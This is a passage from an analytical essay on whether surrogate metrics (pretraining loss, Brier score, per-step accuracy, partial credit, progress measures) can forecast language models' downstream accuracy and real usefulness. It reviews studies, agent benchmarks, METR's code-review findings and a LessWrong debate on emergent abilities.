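Part of the final drop, from rescaled probability to accuracy, occurs because accuracy on one question is either 0 or 1, so it can't correlate perfectly with compute. If only the top fifth of models by compute answer a question correctly, the switch from wrong to right is as clean as possible, but the correlation is only about 0.7. This limit doesn't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because the rescaled probability is continuous. Most of the loss in correlation happens when the wrong options enter the calculation, before answers are scored as right or wrong.

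Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of the wrong options usually rise with the probability of the correct option as compute grows. A likely reason is that larger models get better at predicting what sort of answer fits a question. If the answer is the name of a gas, "nitrogen" and "oxygen" both become more probable. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

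The rescaled probability is a better guide to accuracy, but it doesn't always determine whether the model is right. A model that puts more than 0.5 on the correct option must be right. On a question with four options, a model that puts less than 0.25 on the correct option must be wrong, because some other option then has more. Between those values, whether the model is right depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the other options.

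### Why averages and the Brier score do not repair this

Averaging a benchmark score over many questions doesn't necessarily cancel out these shifts, because a shift that helps on one question may not be offset by an equal shift that hurts on another. Accuracy depends only on whether any wrong option has a higher probability than the correct one, so moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the answer.

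Suppose a model answers 300 questions with four options each, and always gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. In one version, each of the three wrong options gets 0.2. In another, a single wrong option gets the whole remaining 0.6, and it is the first wrong option on 100 questions, the second on another 100 and the third on the rest. In both versions, the correct option averages 0.4 and each wrong option averages 0.2. But accuracy, which scores the most probable option, is 100% in the first version and 0% in the second. Even perfect knowledge of the averages would therefore not be enough to forecast accuracy here.

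The Brier score distinguishes the two versions, with averages of 0.48 and 0.72, but only because its formula includes the wrong options. A forecaster can't calculate the future Brier score or accuracy from a smooth curve for the log-likelihood of the correct option alone. A better (lower) Brier score also doesn't guarantee a better answer. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.31 and the three others 0.23 each answers correctly, with a Brier score of 0.63. A model that gives the correct option 0.45 and one wrong option 0.55 answers incorrectly, with a slightly better score of 0.61. So the Brier score can produce a smooth curve, as it did for LaMDA, and still be hard to forecast.

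Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to the probability of every wrong option on every question. A forecaster could then predict when the correct option will become more probable than all the others. It is an open question whether anyone can extrapolate these trends accurately enough, given how widely the probabilities vary.

These results are about single questions. A valid surrogate for a whole benchmark can leave individual answers undetermined, as long as models with the same surrogate value get the same share of questions right. This could happen if the probabilities of the wrong options were spread similarly in all models with that value. To find out whether equal values do mean equal scores, researchers have to compare different models at the same value, which they have done mainly with pretraining loss.

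### Different sizes at the same loss

The best evidence in favor of pretraining loss comes from families of models trained on the same text. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied six sizes of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same text with the same tokenization. It tested copies of the models, saved during training, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two worked examples in each prompt.

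They plotted average accuracy in several ways. At equal training compute, smaller models did better than larger ones, except for the very smallest. The larger models did better when all had read the same number of tokens. They also plotted accuracy against perplexity on text held back from training. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so models with equal perplexity have equal loss. The curves for the different sizes largely overlapped.

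This is very close to the criterion. Learning a model's size improved predictions based only on its compute or only on the number of tokens it had read, but added little to predictions based on its perplexity. The overlapping curves of Du and colleagues show the same pattern.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) used the relationship to make predictions, in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three different bodies of text. Their link function is a power law in perplexity. Written in terms of the loss x, it is

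y = a × exp(c × x) + b,

where y is the error rate averaged over many tasks and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. They used it to predict the average error of two large runs from experiments that took a twentieth of the compute. One run had 6.9 billion parameters and a standard amount of training text for its size. The other had only 1.4 billion parameters but trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the standard amount. Getting both from one formula requires that loss account for the difference between a large model and a heavily trained small one.

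Both studies averaged over tasks, which hides differences between them. Xia and colleagues saw much larger fluctuations on individual tasks, although accuracy still followed perplexity fairly well. They also examined six tasks on which performance had jumped with scale. Accuracy on these rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8. Until then, the models had been giving increasing probability to both the correct and the incorrect options. In the two largest models, the two probabilities began to diverge at about the same point, much as Wei and colleagues had found with LaMDA.

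Xia and colleagues also generated texts by favoring words that were likely under the 125-million-parameter model but not under the 30-billion-parameter model. The texts were grammatical but made little sense. As training went on, the smallest model gave them more and more probability, while the larger models gave them more at first and then less. So models with the same perplexity do not make identical predictions. Xia and colleagues warn that the link between perplexity and accuracy might be less clear for models with different training text or architectures.

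### Equal loss and unequal performance

Models with equal loss can differ in ability, and *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives clear examples. The researchers trained models to fill in masked words in artificial text from three sources: a randomly generated grammar, a hidden Markov model, and an OPT model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. They knew the exact probabilities behind the text, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and compare models that had almost reached it.

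They then tested what the models had learned about the structure of the text. For example, a model might have to identify a grammatical symbol that did not appear in the sentence. Larger models did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on the three kinds of text. Continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling also improved performance.

Liu and colleagues also trained one model with an extra objective designed to harm its performance on the later tasks while keeping its loss low. Its loss was 3.206, close to the 3.204 of a normally trained model of the same size, but it scored 42.3% on one of the grammar tasks, compared with 49.2% for the normal model. An imaginary model that looked up the correct probabilities had the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but scored only 39.7% on the same task.

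The models did differ on another measurement, flatness, which describes how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. The normally trained model was much flatter than the one with the harmful objective. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training moves toward flatter solutions once the loss reaches its minimum. This suggests a valid surrogate might need to combine several measurements.

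These experiments show that loss can't be a perfect surrogate in general, but they are weaker evidence of how badly it fails in practice. Large models trained on real text are not known to get this close to the lowest possible loss. Liu and colleagues also tested their models by training a new classifier on the models' internal representations or by training the whole model further, neither of which happens when a user asks a chatbot a question. Two models that gave identical probabilities to every possible text would answer every such question in the same way, even if their representations differed.

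With real text, a simpler problem is that loss is an average. Suppose 1% of the text concerns chemistry. Model A's loss is 0.5 higher than model B's on the chemistry text and about 0.005 lower on everything else. The two models have the same overall loss, yet B is likely to do much better on a chemistry exam. Models trained on the same text will probably learn chemistry at a similar overall loss, so this problem may rarely matter when a developer changes only the model's size, but it matters a lot when the developer changes the training text.

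*LLMs on the Line* (2025) supports this distinction. It used more than 6,000 saved copies of models to examine how loss on the training text relates to loss on other text and tasks. The choice of training text affected this relationship most, while model size, context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and the settings of the training algorithm had negligible effects. Even LLaMA and Mamba, which have very different architectures, gave nearly identical curves when trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. The study compared only losses, so it did not test how loss relates to accuracy, which also depends on how the model scores the wrong options.

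By this criterion, pretraining loss works reasonably well as a surrogate when only model size and training length vary, but poorly when the training text varies. This is awkward for developers, because choosing the training text is one of the main decisions they want forecasts for.

### Rankings that depend on the validation text

To compare the losses of models trained on different texts, a researcher has to measure them all on the same validation text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) shows that the choice of validation text can reverse the conclusion.

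They reanalyzed the models that Gadre and colleagues had trained, comparing those trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with those trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. They measured loss on either C4 or a collection of code in 100 programming languages. One task was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. When loss was measured on C4, both groups of models fell on the same curve, so loss passed the test. When it was measured on code, the curves separated, and at the same loss the models trained on C4 scored much higher.

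Lourie and colleagues compared validation loss with performance on CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage. The models did not fall on a single curve, whether loss was measured on C4 or on code. Models trained on RedPajama seemed to reach good performance sooner when loss was measured on C4, while models trained on C4 seemed to reach it sooner when loss was measured on code.

The models' answers are the same in each of these graphs. Changing the validation text only moves each model left or right, according to how well it predicts that text. A model trained on a lot of code will have a low loss on code, whether or not that training helps it answer questions about a story. So whether loss is a valid surrogate depends on the validation text, the task, and the set of models.

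Lourie and colleagues also checked how often performance followed the simple link function across all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested their models on. It did on 18 of them, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups, in which performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose suddenly.

These 28 failures are of different kinds. If performance is flat and then rises at the same loss in every model, loss satisfies Prentice's main condition, but a forecaster can't infer the shape of the link function from the small models. A task on which performance rises and then falls can also satisfy the condition. If there is no trend at all, loss fails the simpler requirement that a surrogate predict the outcome, at least over the range of models tested. The largest of these models had 6.9 billion parameters, so some of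 the flat curves might rise at larger sizes. The 39% therefore measures how often a simple link function worked for these models, which is a stricter test than whether loss determined their performance.

A good fit in one experiment may not hold in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared both in this study and in a later one by Magnusson and colleagues, and found clear differences on three. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The two studies used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the later study showed no trend, but its models covered too narrow a range of losses for one to appear.

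Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. They compare forecasting today to the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned how to design and initialize them. They think better ways of measuring and fitting these relationships might make forecasts reliable too. For now, they advise researchers to check that the relationship holds in their own setting before relying on it.

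## When the surrogate improves and the answers stay useless

A surrogate can predict a score correctly and still improve for a long time while the models' answers remain useless. Whether this is a fault depends on what the surrogate is for.

### Predicting a score and replacing it

People can use a surrogate to predict the future value of the original metric, or they can use it as a replacement and treat an improvement in the surrogate as valuable in itself. They can easily slip from the first use into the second because the same smooth curve illustrates both.

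Wei's example of 15 + 23, where only 38 will do, is an argument against replacing exact-match scoring with a smooth surrogate. Partial credit is arbitrary because an answer can be close in one way and far off in another. The answers 37 and 98 each have one wrong digit, but 37 is off by 1 and 98 is off by 60. Wei also points out that researchers work to raise their benchmark scores. Giving credit for near misses would give them a reason to produce better near misses.

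None of this counts against using a metric as a predictor, because a predictor need not be valuable in itself. Heart patients care about extra beats only as a sign of what will happen to them. Similarly, if the edit distances of small models reliably predicted when a larger model would start answering 38, edit distance would be very useful for forecasting arithmetic ability, even though it would still be useless for grading it.

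### A task of a hundred steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all succeed. If the steps are independent and the model never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing the task is its per-step accuracy raised to the power of 100. This is the formula for exact match, with steps in place of tokens.

| Per-step accuracy | Chance of completing 100 steps | Task length completed half the time |
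|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.00003 | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 693 steps |

The last column follows from a formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p),

where p is the per-step accuracy, s is the success rate the user wants (here 0.5), and H is the number of steps at which the model achieves it.

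Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the model's errors and makes success more than 200 times as likely. But a user who gave the better model 20 of these tasks would most likely see it fail all 20. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to per-step accuracy, but it raises the share of tasks completed from 37% to 90%. Anyone who treats per-step accuracy as a measure of usefulness will overrate the early gain and underrate the late one. Sinha and colleagues are mostly worried about underrating late gains. They argue that scores on short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task a model can complete is still growing fast.

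In this example, per-step accuracy perfectly predicts the chance of success, because each value corresponds to exactly one chance. Users see no benefit for so long because the link function is almost flat when per-step accuracy is low.

Crossing that flat stretch could take a lot of compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, if the loss follows a standard scaling law. A developer could therefore use 90 times as much compute to raise per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95, and the model would still fail almost all 100-step tasks. This estimate is rough because it applies a law for general text to a particular task and holds training methods fixed, while developers also reduce errors with better data and algorithms.

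### How real models depart from the formula

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy on a very simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, got the total right less than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

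To find out why, the researchers inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier answers, and the more they inserted, the more mistakes the model made later. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 in reasoning mode completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Accuracy on the first step is a poor surrogate for success on long tasks because two models can both be nearly perfect at the start and still differ greatly in how many steps they can complete.

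Results from an older experiment on operating apps, in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024), were closer to the formula. Per-step accuracy stayed about the same however long the task was. But the share of tasks that a specially trained model completed fell from 21.3% for five-step tasks to 7.6% for six-step tasks, with per-step accuracy between 64% and 71%. The formula gives 11% to 18% for five steps and 7% to 13% for six, so it gets the general level right but doesn't explain why success fell by nearly two-thirds with one extra step. The six-step tasks may have been harder in other ways, or there may have been too few of them to measure the rate well.

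### When partial progress is worth something

Many tasks are less strict than the 100-step example. A partial result is useful if checking and finishing it takes less time than doing the job from scratch. Rough drafts and translations with a few clumsy sentences usually pass this test. A form with half its fields filled in correctly and the rest blank saves some typing. If some of the filled-in fields are wrong and nobody knows which, the user has to check them all and may save no time. Sums, bookings, payments and proofs, however, are mostly all-or-nothing.

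There is direct evidence that translators benefit from gradual improvements in models, without the models having to cross a threshold first. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, either with one of 13 language models or without help. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute made the translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations.

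Computer code is a harder case. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed 15 code changes written by an AI system and judged that none could go into the project as written (*Research Update*, 2025). It estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix a change, or 26 minutes if the change had already passed the project's tests. Spending 26 minutes on a fix saves time if a programmer would have needed three hours to do the job, but not if the job would have taken 20 minutes.

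The same improvement can also matter more to some users than to others. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks the model's code at regular intervals and wants each piece to be right more often. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can complete reliably enough. By the table above, if the first engineer checks every ten steps, a rise in per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the share of correct pieces from 35% to 60%. If the second engineer has only 100-step jobs to hand over, the same rise makes no visible difference.

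People can also prevent a better model from producing better work. In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) reports an experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. On analysis and writing tasks, expert graders scored the models' unaided answers about half a point higher on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute. The strongest models scored above 6. But when people worked with the models, the average grade was about 4.35 whichever model they used. The participants improved the weaker models' drafts and made the stronger models' drafts worse.

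Newer models did save these workers time, about 8% per year of progress. Merali estimated that compute alone saved about 6% for each tenfold increase, with too much uncertainty to rule out no effect. But the quality of a model's unaided answers did not predict the quality of the finished work here, even though the tasks rewarded partial progress. The participants used a basic chat interface and might have done better with other tools or more practice.

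### A translation loss that kept falling

In the 100-step example, the surrogate remains a good predictor while the answers are useless. A surrogate can also improve because it has stopped tracking the original metric.

Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found a case of this in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on web text in various languages, saved copies along the way, and then trained each copy further on a set of translations. They scored the resulting translations with BLEU, ROUGE and COMET, and measured cross-entropy loss on the correct translations. Because this loss comes from the task itself, one might expect it to be a more reliable surrogate than loss on general text.

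When the web text was half English and half the target language, adding more of it lowered the loss and raised the translation scores, and both followed simple curves. The results were less consistent when models pretrained only on English web text translated from English to French. If the set of translations was fairly small (42 or 210 million tokens), the BLEU score rose at first, but beyond a certain amount of web text it fluctuated and sometimes fell. The loss kept falling along a smooth power law.

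A developer who looked only at the loss would have concluded that more English text was worth adding. Isik and colleagues call this a poor decision and recommend judging training text by translation scores instead.

The paper attributes the break to a poor match between the web text and the task, which is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. The break also appeared in models trained only on German or only on Romanian text, and not in models trained only on French. Yet for translation from English to German, BLEU followed its curve even when the web text was entirely French or entirely Romanian. A poor match seems to make a break possible but not certain, so a forecaster couldn't have relied on it as a warning sign.

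BLEU is an imperfect measure of quality too, so the fall might partly reflect the scoring rule. COMET works differently and shows the same pattern, which makes this less likely. Another possible reason is that the loss measures how well a model predicts each word of a correct translation given the correct words before it, while a model translating by itself has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes.

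A flat link function and a broken one can look the same in small models, because in both cases the surrogate improves and the original metric does not. The forecaster should expect the original metric to improve eventually if the link is flat but stable, but if it has broken, further improvement in the surrogate may never lead to better answers.

### Half the credit and a fifth of the tasks

Newer tests of AI agents often report partial and full success side by side. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking, typing and running code. It has 108 tasks, and the median task would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The first version of the test gave credit only for complete success, so an agent that did nothing got the same score as one that missed only a final check. The developers found this too coarse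 for long tasks and added an average of about 27 checkpoints per task.

*RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same test, writes the two scores as follows:

partial = 100 × Σ sᵢ / N

binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Here sᵢ is the share of the credit that the agent earned on task i, and N is the number of tasks.

In its best setting, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks, so it must have earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a similar gap for Qwen's own agent, which had a partial score of 48.4% and completed 18.5% of tasks.

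The formula for independent steps would not have predicted this gap. If Opus 4.8 had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 0.548, it would have completed fewer than one task in ten million. It completed one in five, so it must have passed nearly all the checkpoints on some tasks and few on others. A forecaster therefore has to measure how partial credit relates to completed tasks instead of multiplying probabilities.

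Even a measured relationship between partial credit and task completion may not be exact for a single model. Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score in two settings, 49.1% when it could take one action at a time and 48.9% when it could take several. But it completed 13.9% of the tasks in the first setting and 18.2% in the second. The difference in completion is only about five tasks, so it could be due to chance.

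The longest tasks come closest to the 100-step example. No model in the comparison completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes, although partial scores stayed high. But 44% of the tasks that would take a person less than half an hour were also hard for the agents, often because they had to react to a moving screen or check an image.

One task is to file a claim for travel expenses. The agent has to read the company's rules, find the receipts, compare them with bank charges, and answer an email that arrives while it is working. Agents did much of this and submitted the claim, but with details missing or wrong. Partial credit is a fair measure of how far they got, but an incorrect claim that has already gone to the finance department may be worse for the employee than no claim.

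### The perplexity at which a model can refactor a codebase

In 2023, users of the forum LessWrong discussed Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that jumps in ability can come from the choice of metric. One commenter objected that straight lines on abstract graphs don't help much if you don't know how they relate to concrete tasks. The commenter did not know "at what level of perplexity you can refactor codebases autonomously" (refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does).

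This is a strong objection to forecasts that stop at the surrogate. A forecaster may predict next year's perplexity to three decimal places and still not know whether the model will be able to do the job. Fogelson and colleagues made much the same point three years later, writing that "it's not obvious how to translate loss into utility". But the objection does not show that a translation is impossible, and a measured link function from perplexity to the useful outcome would answer it.

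The link would also have to extend beyond the one Wei asked for, which goes from loss to a score such as exact match. For code, the original metric is usually the share of problems on which the model's changes pass a set of tests, and passing tests is itself a surrogate for work that a project can use.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures this last step. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with automated tests for the solutions. METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written code changes, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore reported the models' results as a percentage of that figure.

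Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below their test score. METR warns that this is not a fixed limit on what the models can do, since they had only one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

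A forecaster can't subtract 24 points from every future test score, because the gap varied between models. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many solutions went from failing the tests to passing them, but the maintainers rejected most of these for poor code quality, and the share they approved hardly rose. GPT-5 also wrote lower-quality code than the Claude models. Passing tests doesn't meet the criterion for a valid surrogate, because knowing which model wrote the code still helps predict whether a maintainer will accept it. There is weak evidence that the gap grew over time, but that evidence largely disappears if the comparison includes only the models that were the best available at their release.

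To answer the commenter fully, researchers would have to connect perplexity to test scores, test scores to accepted changes, and accepted changes to hours of work saved. They could also skip the intermediate measures, as Merali did by relating training compute directly to translators' speed. Either way, they can measure a link only where some models already succeed. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, they should expect it to complete a 100-step refactoring job about once in 38,000 attempts.

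## Why choosing after training is easier than choosing before

Once researchers know how the large models scored, they can search for a surrogate whose trend across smaller models predicts those scores. A forecaster who has results only from the small models must guess the rest of the curve. Finding a good surrogate afterward is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have forecast the scores before training.

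### Straightening a known curve

Let a(C) be the accuracy of a model trained with compute C, and suppose that accuracy always rises with compute, however unevenly. Each level of accuracy then goes with exactly one level of compute. The inverse function, a⁻¹, converts an accuracy back into that level of compute, and a researcher can use it to define a new metric:

s = a⁻¹(accuracy) = a⁻¹(a(C)) = C

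The new metric equals compute, so its graph against compute is a perfectly straight line. This is true even if accuracy stayed near zero for most of the range and then shot up. The argument against reading much into such a line has three premises:

1. For any curve that always rises, there is a rescaling that makes it straight, namely the inverse of the curve.
2. Researchers know this inverse only over the range where they have observed the curve.
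3. To forecast a larger model's accuracy, they need to know the curve outside that range.

It follows that a straight line drawn afterward doesn't show that the result was predictable.

Once GPT-3's results on three-digit addition are known, it is easy to define a metric that rises in exact proportion to model size. An "addition index" could equal 13 at 8% accuracy, which the 13-billion-parameter model reached, and 175 at 80%, which the 175-billion-parameter model reached. But someone who had seen only the smaller models, which almost never got a sum right, could not have known to assign 175 to 80%.

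The argument applies most directly to metrics that only rescale the original score. Edit distance and answer log-likelihood, by contrast, contain information that the original score lacks.

However, the same problem returns in the link function. In a two-stage forecast, a(C) = g(f(C)), where f is the surrogate's curve and g is the link function. If the forecaster can extrapolate f perfectly, all their uncertainty about a at the large model's scale comes from uncertainty about g.

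### Two curves with the same beginning

Many scores follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. A common formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

accuracy = L / (1 + 10^(m − x))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, L is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, and m is the midpoint, where accuracy reaches half the ceiling. Curve A has a ceiling of 1 and a midpoint of 24. Curve B has a ceiling of 0.1 and a midpoint of 23.

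| Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy on curve A | Accuracy on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 10²² | 0.0099 | 0.0091 |
| 10²³ | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.50 | 0.091 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.91 | 0.10 |

A developer with models at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP would see nearly the same results in both cases. But at 10²⁵ FLOP, the model answers 90% of questions correctly in one case and 10% in the other.

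The curves start out alike because, when x is far below m, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters. Accuracy is then approximately

L × 10^(x − m),

which grows tenfold each time compute does. The small models reveal only the product L × 10^(−m), and this is 10⁻²⁴ for both curves. They can't show whether the ceiling is high and far away or low and close.

A larger test would be of limited help. At 10²² FLOP, the two accuracies differ by about 0.0008, so the test would need about 57,000 independent questions for that gap to be twice the standard error. Even a test that large would identify the right answer only if the developer already knew it was exactly A or B.

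In practice, the developer also has to estimate how steep the curve is. Suppose curve B is the true curve, and the developer measures the first two models perfectly but assumes that the ceiling is 1. A slightly less steep logistic curve passes through both points. It predicts an accuracy of 0.88 at 10²⁵ FLOP, when the true value is 0.10.

Suppose the developer also has an ideal surrogate, an answer log-likelihood that rises in a straight line with x and takes the same values in both cases. The developer can predict the large model's log-likelihood exactly but still doesn't know whether that value corresponds to an accuracy of 0.91 or 0.10. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar point, writing that S-curves should be extremely hard to predict before their inflection point, especially if nothing guarantees that the curve is logistic.

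Sampling many answers to each question could sometimes tell the curves apart. Accuracy might stop at 10% because nine-tenths of the questions need something the models never learn. The small model would then answer the remaining tenth correctly about 9% of the time and get none of the others right. On curve A, it might instead have about a 1% chance on every question. But sampling would not help if accuracy stopped at 10% for a reason that affects all questions equally, such as a formatting fault that spoils nine answers in ten.

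### Picking from many metrics

Researchers can also choose from a large number of metrics, and some will look good by luck. Imagine a worthless metric that puts models in a random order. Four models have 24 possible orders, so the metric has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them correctly by size. BIG-Bench has about 40 metrics. If all 40 were worthless and independent of each other, the chance that at least one would rank the four models by size is

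1 − (23/24)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.82.

With eight models there are 40,320 possible orders, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. Testing more models therefore protects very well against luck.

Larger models are better at nearly everything, so many metrics rise with scale, and a researcher can pick the one whose curve has the most convenient shape. The researcher can also choose the type of curve and the horizontal axis. With 40 metrics, three types of curve and two possible axes, there are 240 combinations. The best of them will usually fit the models used to choose it better than it fits the next model. The researcher can measure this difference by choosing a combination with some of the models and testing it on the others.

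This complaint applies even to loss, the most trusted metric in the field. A LessWrong commenter quoted an older passage in which the writer Gwern imagines an interview with someone who forecasts AI progress from bits per character, a form of loss. Asked how he knows the metric is right, the forecaster admits that researchers chose it "post hoc out of a few thousand metrics" after seeing that it worked.

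But a metric chosen because it fits current models can still be tested on later ones, since it was fixed before they were trained. Loss has passed this kind of test, since OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from much smaller models. Gwern's more serious complaint is that forecasters have no link function from loss to real abilities, such as hacking computers.

Sometimes the right surrogate is obvious before training. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* gives the example of an athlete learning to jump over a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach would know to measure height from the first day, because clearing the hurdle depends mainly on height. The coach also knows the link function, because the athlete must jump higher than one meter to clear the hurdle.

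For many real tasks, nobody knows beforehand which metric will improve smoothly. According to the post, people may be unable to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, "especially not before we solve the task". Once a model has reorganized a large codebase by itself, for example, researchers can study how it succeeded, find the steps at which earlier models failed, and measure those steps in the old models. They may well find a smooth curve, but they needed the successful model to know which steps to measure.

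### The dispute on LessWrong

On May 2, 2023, Matthew Barnett posted a link on LessWrong to the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. The discussion soon turned to whether the paper's smooth metrics were just a product of hindsight.

One commenter argued that emergence is interesting because it happens on natural metrics, which people choose before they know the results. Nobody designed the BIG-Bench tasks to produce jumps, and accuracy often corresponds to what people want in the real world. The commenter was much less impressed when researchers picked a different metric for each case afterward to remove the jump, then presented this as evidence that emergence is predictable.

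A defender of the paper replied that edit distance and the Brier score are nearly as natural as accuracy. Someone could want to give partial credit for near misses without having heard of emergence. Teachers usually mark answers right or wrong, but this may be because it takes little effort and they can't see the probabilities in a student's head. The defender also predicted that if researchers continue to use edit distance and the Brier score, they will continue to see progress without jumps on most benchmarks. If that came true, it would partly refute the charge of fitting curves after the fact.

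About two and a half years after the paper came out, a further reply asked what these metrics had successfully predicted in that time.

The critic is right that Schaeffer and colleagues smoothed results that were already known, but the charge that they used a different metric for each case is too strong. The paper used edit distance mainly for written answers and the Brier score for multiple choice. Using two rules for two broad types of task leaves much less room for lucky choices than picking from thousands of metrics would.

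Du and colleagues found a threshold in Brier scores on two sets of exam questions, which counts against the defender's prediction. But two benchmarks are too few to refute a claim about most benchmarks, and accuracy had already shown a threshold on both. A fair test would apply both metrics, unchanged, to a wide range of newer benchmarks. Edit distance would be hard to use on many of these, because a correct solution to a programming problem can differ from the reference solution in almost every token.

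The two commenters were also asking for different things. The defender's prediction is about smoothness, and if it is correct, the metrics were not tailored to one set of results. The critic wanted to know what the metrics had predicted, and answering that also requires a link function.

In another comment, a defender of the paper made the stronger claim that, with the right measurement, people could predict the scale needed for a given level of performance before any model reached it. A sceptic replied that they had not seen this succeed. In their experience, either the benchmark was not very smooth or it stopped tracking performance on the real task at an unexpected time. When asked for examples, the sceptic described some from memory but linked to no charts, so the exchange left the sceptic's claim untested.

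The participants agreed on why the question matters. One of the paper's defenders worried that models might suddenly become able to break into computers, but would worry far more if nobody could predict when.

### Smooth progress measures in grokking

Experiments on small networks show how much a researcher may need to know before choosing a smooth metric. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network soon gets all its training sums right, but its accuracy on other sums stays near chance for a long time before it jumps.

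Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 study of such networks by Nanda and colleagues, who analyzed a trained network and found that it added numbers with trigonometric identities, much as one might add two angles on a clock face. Nanda and colleagues then defined progress measures, quantities calculated from a network's internals that change continuously as a mechanism forms. When they applied these measures to copies of the network saved earlier in training, they found that the trigonometric mechanism had grown gradually throughout the long plateau, while the network still relied on memorized answers. Its accuracy on new sums jumped when the mechanism was complete and the memorizing parts disappeared.

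So a smooth surrogate existed, but the researchers could define it only after they knew what the network would learn. Someone watching during the plateau would have had no reason to look for trigonometry, and could not have been sure that the network would ever stop memorizing.

*Emergent abilities and grokking* describes a similar result for networks that learn parity, which is whether a certain set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The error drops abruptly, while the network's weights on the relevant bits grow gradually. Researchers can track those weights during training because they set the problem and know which bits matter. They don't have the equivalent knowledge for a large language model learning to do research or write software.

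Understanding a finished network can still lead to predictions. In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing mechanism and a generalizing one, which differ in how efficiently they use the network's weights. From this theory they predicted, and then confirmed by experiment, two new behaviors called "ungrokking", in which a network that had learned to generalize loses the ability, and "semi-grokking", in which a network generalizes only partly. These confirmed predictions are much stronger evidence for the theory than its fit to the original results.

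Researchers have found similar patterns in language models. In one study that Barez and colleagues describe, a model developed internal structures for tracking syntax before its score on a grammar test improved. In another, the mechanisms for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, shortly before it improved. Measuring these structures might in principle give early warning of a new ability. But Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers identify the structure in the finished model and then look for it in copies saved earlier in training.

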